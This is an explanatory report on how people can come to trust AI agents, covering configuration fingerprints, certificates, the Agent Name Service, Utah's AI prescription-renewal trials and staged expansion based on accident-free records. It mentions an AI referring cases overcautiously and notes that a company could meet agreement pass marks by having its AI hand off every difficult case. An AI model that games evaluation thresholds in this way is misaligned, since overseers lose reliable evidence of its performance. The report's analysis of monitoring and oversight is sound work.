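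A reputation can be useful as information even when it fails as a threat, so this conclusion is too strong. A thermometer doesn't respond to incentives, but its past readings are good evidence of its accuracy. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete agents with a fixed model and scaffold were very reliable. An agent's record is also good evidence about an exact copy, and it is still some evidence after an update, since an update rarely changes every answer.

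The objection is much stronger when the score's owner can change the agent in secret. The shop owner then can't tell how much to discount the old record, because she doesn't know whether the agent has changed. The prospect of a bad rating, like the threat of losing a licence, can also restrain only the operator.

### How much of the agent a name should cover

Hu and colleagues' main remedy for silent changes is to bind an agent's identity to its configuration. The identity could include a fingerprint of the agent's model, instructions and tools, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character in those files. Any change would then be visible, and under their proposal it would also trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. A company that wants to keep its instructions secret could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement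 is true without revealing the details behind it.

A fingerprint identifies a configuration but doesn't show that it is safe. Shops that rent a model can't fingerprint it, because the provider holds the files. They would need the provider to sign a statement of which version answered each request.

Deciding how much the fingerprint should cover is also hard. Hu and colleagues call this the "granularity problem" but do not solve it. The table lists the main choices.

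| What the identity covers | What starts a new record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's family of models | A switch to another family | Misses updates and new instructions |
| Model version, instructions, tools and scaffold | Any deliberate change by the operator | A trivial edit can end a long record |
| All of these, plus memory | Almost every job | No record ever grows |

If the shop's agent writes a note after each refund, the strictest choice would split 2,000 refunds into 2,000 records of one refund each. Even under the middle choice, an agent that decides 200 refunds a week and changes slightly every Monday could never have more than 200 in its current record. By the rule of three, a week without a serious loss would show only that such losses affect at most 1.5% of refunds.

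The middle choice still seems best, with one amendment. The registry should start a new record after each change but keep the old ones visible under the same name, with a description of what changed. A buyer could then count the earlier results in full after a spelling correction, in part after a change of tools, and hardly at all after a change of model. The operator should also log changes to the memory so somebody can investigate if the agent's behaviour drifts.

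### Making somebody answer for the agent

The simplest reply to Hu and colleagues is that the operator should answer for whatever the agent does. If the refund agent's supplier must pay for its mistakes, the supplier has a reason to test each update, whether or not penalties affect the agent itself. Hu and colleagues accept that this works today for services with an identifiable operator. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of a long chain may be blamed for something she couldn't control. It fails completely if nobody is in charge, as with an abandoned agent that keeps running or one that pays its own bills. They think the market is moving in that direction. For now, a shop can avoid the problem by refusing to deal with an agent unless a known company is responsible for it.

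Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose a new legal entity for agents, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court, so an injured customer would always have somebody to sue. They also expect that owning resources would push these corporations to become stable and pursue consistent goals, since erratic ones would lose what they had. Hu and colleagues welcome the idea but say it restructures liability without making the agent itself answerable to its reputation.

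That may be enough for a customer who mainly wants compensation. The greater risk is that owners will create corporations with almost no assets and abandon them after a fraud, as people already do with shell companies. A legal name would then be nearly as cheap as a new wallet. Preventing this would require the corporation to hold capital or insurance that grows with the business it handles, much like the deposits in Gatta and colleagues' model.

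A third possibility is for the operator to hold the reputation. Customers can judge a restaurant by its name even when the cooks change, because the owner chooses the cooks and loses money if the food gets worse. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a company's reputation works because shareholders, managers and employees suffer when the company fails. An operator's reputation would also survive a model update.

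A supplier with an excellent reputation may be careful, honest about changes and quick to pay for damage, but its new insurance agent could still be bad at insurance. The most relevant part of the supplier's record is how its past updates turned out. If 20 updates in a row had caused no serious new failures, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of harmful updates at about 15%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 such updates. Customers would also need a way to check that the supplier had reported the harmful ones.

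## Certificates and staged authority for AI agents

A supplier could leave harmful updates out of its account of its history, so a customer may want a third party to vouch for an agent. A certificate is a checkable statement by a named issuer that an agent has certain properties. The issuer can set an expiry date or revoke the certificate sooner.

### How a customer would check a certificate

Chan and colleagues compare certificates for agents to those that let a browser confirm who controls a website's domain. An agent's user, the company that runs it or an outside auditor could make the statement in a certificate. The statement might describe the tools the agent can use, its abilities after any modifications, how it handles sensitive information, or how much it may do without human approval.

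Suppose a testing company has certified a supplier's refund agent, and the shop owner wants to check the certificate. If it worked like a website's, there would be four steps:

1. The tester examines the agent, writes down what it found and for which configuration, and signs the statement with a secret key.
2. The shop's software uses the tester's public key to confirm that the tester signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.
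3. The software sends the agent a random number, and the agent signs it with its own secret key, which matches a public key in the certificate. An impostor with only a copy of the certificate couldn't do this.
4. Before each job, the software checks a public list of certificates that the tester has revoked.

The signed number shows that whoever is answering holds the supplier's key, but not which model produced the answer. The supplier could connect a cheaper model to the same key. Chan and colleagues leave some questions open, including how a customer can match a certificate to the agent she is dealing with. A fingerprint of the configuration would help, provided someone she trusts can confirm it.

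Revocation depends on somebody telling the tester that the agent has changed or failed. Chan and colleagues don't settle what should trigger revocation, but they point out that claims about an agent's future behaviour can become outdated as it keeps running. If nobody reports a change, a shorter certificate limits the damage, since one that lasts a week can mislead customers for only a few days instead of almost a year for a one-year certificate.

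### What a certifier can know

Chan and colleagues think a certificate should contain only claims that people can feasibly establish. A tester can confirm that separate software stops the refund agent from paying more than a set amount, and can report that the agent behaved well in 900 staged trials. But a tester can't establish that the agent will never lie to a customer, and including that claim in a certificate would give a false sense of security. Some other claims could be checked, but doing so would be impractical or invasive. For example, certifying that an agent has never dealt with a particular other agent might require reading all its logs.

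A certifier may also be careless. TRUSTe, an American company now called TrustArc, sold seals that websites displayed as a promise to respect visitors' privacy. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the company often made no checks. In 2014 it settled US government charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it.

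Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose 100 companies sell refund agents and ten of them are dishonest. All ten apply for a seal because they need one to win customers, but only 30 of the 90 honest companies do. If the certifier approves everyone, a quarter of the companies with a seal are dishonest, and none of those without one are. If it catches eight of the ten, only 6% of the companies with a seal are dishonest, compared with 12% of the rest. In this example, companies with a seal are less likely to be dishonest only if the certifier catches more than two-thirds of the dishonest applicants. A buyer should therefore ask a certifier how many applicants it rejects.

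TRUSTe earned its income from the websites it certified, so it had little reason to reject them. An insurer has a better incentive, because it pays when an agent it has approved does harm. Doctronic, an American company whose AI renews prescriptions, says it has a malpractice policy for the AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But insurers have few past claims to use in pricing such policies, so a policy is only modest evidence of safety.

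### A name that proves identity but not skill

Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification for naming AI agents and checking their identity. The project's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes how ANS links an agent's name to an internet domain, a certificate and a public log. Another agent can then confirm that the registration is current and that the agent it is dealing with holds the right key. ANS is one of the Linux Foundation's open-source projects. In late 2026 its specifications were still drafts, but developers could already run software based on them.

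ANS establishes an agent's identity and leaves its permissions to each application. The shop owner could confirm that an agent belongs to her courier without knowing whether its damage reports are accurate. The agent's name also includes a version number, which would help her separate the agent's old record from its new one, but only if the operator changes the number whenever it changes the configuration.

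### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a way for an AI agent to earn more authority as its record grows. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah has waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In January 2026 the state announced a 12-month trial with Doctronic. The company's agent may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It checks the patient's identity and pill bottle, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*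 (2026) sets out how human review will shrink:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's application relied partly on trust earned in other settings. It mentioned more than 14 million earlier chats and a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Once the trial began, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the AI got worse. But using the urgent-care figure to predict agreement on renewals would have given too high an estimate.

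The 91% comes from the trial's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. When the reviewing physician disagreed, it was because they wanted more information, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% to a physician, who judged the referral overcautious 31% of the time. Overall, the first reviewer agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions.

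The sample was small and the reviewers worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. The 97% figure is also lenient, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks.

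After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the office had no robust evidence yet of benefits to patients. A physician had to authorise every prescription at this stage, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Even if 250 patients came to no serious harm, the rule of three would only put the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at 1.2%.

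The trial covers drugs with very different risks, from vitamins to blood thinners. The agreement sorts them into nine classes, so if the first 250 patients were spread evenly, each class would have about 28. A perfect record on 28 patients is still consistent with a failure rate of about 11%. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review 250 decisions in each class, but the agreement counts 250 patients in total. Reviewing 250 per class would be much safer, because good results on hundreds of vitamin renewals wouldn't show how the AI handles blood thinners.

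Utah set pass marks for a second trial, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. These pass marks allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have a 13% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. If it passed the first, physicians would find the problem only after about 30 questionable decisions had reached pharmacies.

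Doctronic's 91% would fall far short of Legion's pass marks, and many physicians might too. If two competent physicians agree only 91% of the time, even an excellent AI can't be expected to agree with either of them 98% of the time. Agreement may be higher for Legion's narrower list of drugs. If it isn't, a company could still reach the mark by having its AI hand off every difficult case, or by counting second opinions. A better test would compare how often the AI disagrees with a physician to how often two physicians disagree, and separately count decisions that could cause serious harm.

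Later changes to the software could also weaken the record. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some decisions overcautious. The state seems in no hurry for this, since its data sheet, quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic did make approval easier, the AI would start approving borderline cases that it used to pass to physicians. Its earlier approvals would be little evidence of how well it handles those cases, yet the trial's phases count patients regardless of which version of the software served them.

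### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah's program has spread quickly. The state's medical board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live, and in April 2026 it called for the system's immediate suspension. The state kept the trial going and later set up a working group with the board. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, thinks most of the drugs in the trial are low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use soon leads to many more.

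In October 2026 Utah approved three more trials. One lets Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The others cover prescription refills and plans for pelvic floor therapy. All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

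It is sensible to start Nolla's AI with its own staged review, because Doctronic's record on renewals is no evidence that a different AI can recognise acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services in its proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

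| | What it covers | Evidence | Link to a version | When it ends | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | The agent's identity | Control of a domain and a key | Version number in the name | When the registration is no longer current | Draft specifications |
| Doctronic trial | Renewals of 192 drugs | Physicians' reviews, in three phases | Phases count patients, not versions | After 12 months, or sooner if the state ends it | Still in phase 1 after seven months |
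| Legion trial | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | Physicians' reviews, with pass marks of 98% and 99% | Stages count requests | After 12 months | Approved |
| Nolla trial | First prescriptions for acne | Physicians' reviews, in three stages | Written approval for changes to the proposal | 12 months after launch | Approved in October |

Utah is also considering whether to license AI systems much as it licenses physicians. Under one model in the state's slides, the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would then monitor the AI during a "digital residency", and the professional licensing division would handle continuing enforcement after that. Other models would have the AI work under a physician's supervision, require evidence from structured trials, or monitor it throughout its life for declining performance. In the US Congress, a bill introduced in January 2025 would let an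 AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if both the relevant state and the FDA authorise it.

Narrow permissions, like surgeons' hospital privileges, suit AI's uneven skills better than a broad licence earned through a residency, and Utah's current trials already use them. A residency is attractive because it would test how an AI works with real patients, but a licensed AI would also need a rule for updates, since a new model wouldn't have done the residency.

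### How fast to expand

Utah's phases have round numbers, which the agreement doesn't derive from a limit on risk. Bishop and colleagues offer a way to derive such numbers, by asking how much longer a system with a clean record so far can run before the chance of a failure exceeds some limit. Each stretch without a failure then justifies a longer one.

Suppose an assessor starts with confidence P that a system has no fault that could cause a serious failure. If it does have one, it fails in some unknown share of cases. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through its record so far without failing. If the next stretch is k times as long as the record,

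chance of no failure in the next stretch = [P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest chance of no failure. If P is 90% and k is 5, that value is about 0.69, and the chance of no failure is 94%. The most worrying fault is therefore a moderately frequent one, because a more frequent fault would probably have shown up already and a rarer one would probably stay hidden throughout the next stretch.

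The table shows how much initial confidence the assessor needs in order to extend a system's use by different amounts.

| Next stretch, as a multiple of the clean record | For a 90% chance of no failure | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

If the shop owner began with 90% confidence that her agent would never cause a serious loss under the present limit, then after 2,000 clean refunds there would be at least a 95% chance that the next 6,000 would cause no serious loss. If she began with only 50% confidence, the same record would support that claim for just the next 400 refunds. A short record can support these claims because they are far more modest than a failure rate of one in 100,000. Such claims are often enough to decide whether to keep an agent running until the next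 review.

Bishop and colleagues give an example with driverless test cars, each driving 10,000 kilometres a month. The assessor is 80% confident that the cars cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which over a short test is almost the same as never causing one. She wants at least a 90% chance of no accident in each new stretch, so k is 3.

| Month | Cars | Clean car-months so far | Further car-months the record supports |
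|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 car-months last about 4.3 months, or less if the fleet keeps growing. In another of the paper's examples, five vehicles run without an accident for two years, and then ten more join every month. That record supports only about ten more months of operation. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that extends this to 15.4 months.

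The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and it covers only records without a failure. A single accident ends all confidence in future operation. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, because an acceptably safe car should hardly ever have an accident that early. They also warn that a small test may not cover all the conditions of wider use, since one car can't visit every region where a fleet will drive.

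### Who takes the early risk

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless car safety, objects that this kind of expansion exposes the public to undue risk. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he applies the objection even to cars that their developers argue are probably perfect. He would rather base expansion on the safety case, meaning the whole argument and evidence that a system is safe, than on accident-free testing alone.

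The driverless-car example shows why the objection matters. The cars have no record yet to justify their first month. An assessor who is 80% confident in them accepts a 20% chance that they don't meet the standard. The people who share the road with the first car become part of the test without being asked, and they get little of the benefit if it succeeds.

An agent that only makes decisions can often build a record without putting anyone at such risk. In the first phase of Utah's trial, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so the AI's mistakes count against it but should rarely reach a patient. The next 1,000 patients take more risk because their reviews come afterwards, though the agreement requires their consent. The objection is weaker in the shop, where the owner bears most of the losses and can usually correct a mistaken refusal. A clerk can also check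 every decision at first, which takes little more than her time.

Each update may also introduce a new fault. If every new version has a 90% chance of being free of serious faults, independently of the others, the chance that seven versions are all free of them is about 48% (0.9⁷). If each version also starts with no record, its first users take the early risk again. Koopman makes the same objection to releasing updates in phases. Unless someone can justify counting the old version's record, Bishop and colleagues' method suits only software that changes rarely, and a company that updates its agent every week would spend much of its time in the first stage.

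### A certificate for the refund agent

The owner could combine these ideas in a certificate for her agent. She could issue it herself for use in her shop, but another business would want an independent tester to sign it.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| The agent may decide alone | Routine refunds at this shop, up to the present limit |
| The agent may propose and a clerk decides | Disputed refunds |
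| Not covered | Insurance claims, work for other shops, and larger payments |
| Configuration | A named model version, with its instructions, tools and scaffold, and a log of changes to its memory |
| Evidence | Two errors in 1,900 routine refunds, five in 100 disputed ones, no known serious loss, and 900 staged trials of its conduct |
| Continuing checks | A clerk reviews a random 5% of routine refunds each month |
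| Expiry | After 12 months |
| Immediate lapse | Any change to the configuration, a serious loss, a false message to a customer, or a doubling of the share of disputes |
| Who answers for mistakes | The named operator |

The agent's record supports letting it handle routine refunds alone, but its record on disputes is still too weak for that. With two errors in 1,900 routine refunds, the owner can be 95% confident that it gets no more than about one in 300 wrong. When the certificate lapses, a clerk should approve every payment until the agent has passed its old cases and staged trials again. If the certificate lapsed because someone corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions, this retesting might take an afternoon.

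To extend the certificate to disputed refunds, the owner should set a pass mark in advance. Suppose she could accept an error rate of 5% but not 10%. A clerk could check the agent's proposals on the next 300 disputes, and the agent would pass if it made no more than 21 errors. An agent with a true error rate of 10% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would pass about 95% of the time. At the present rate of disputes, the test would take about 6,000 refunds, and the owner would need to keep the same model until it was over. She should also have the agent repeat the staged trials that involve disputes, to check its conduct.

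The owner would need to raise the limit in smaller steps than the hundredfold increase she was considering. If the limit is now $50, tripling it each time would take it to $5,000 in five steps. At each step, a clerk would review every refund above the old limit until the agent had made 500 decisions that would have caused no serious loss without the clerk. A loss that the clerk prevented would count as a failure. If the owner had started the step with 90% confidence in the agent, then after those 500 refunds there would be at least a 95% chance that it could handle another 1,500 without the clerk and cause no serious loss.

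She would have to justify the 90% again at every step, because larger refunds attract more skilful fraudsters. Most of the 500 would come from honest customers, so the clerk should add some staged frauds at the new amount.
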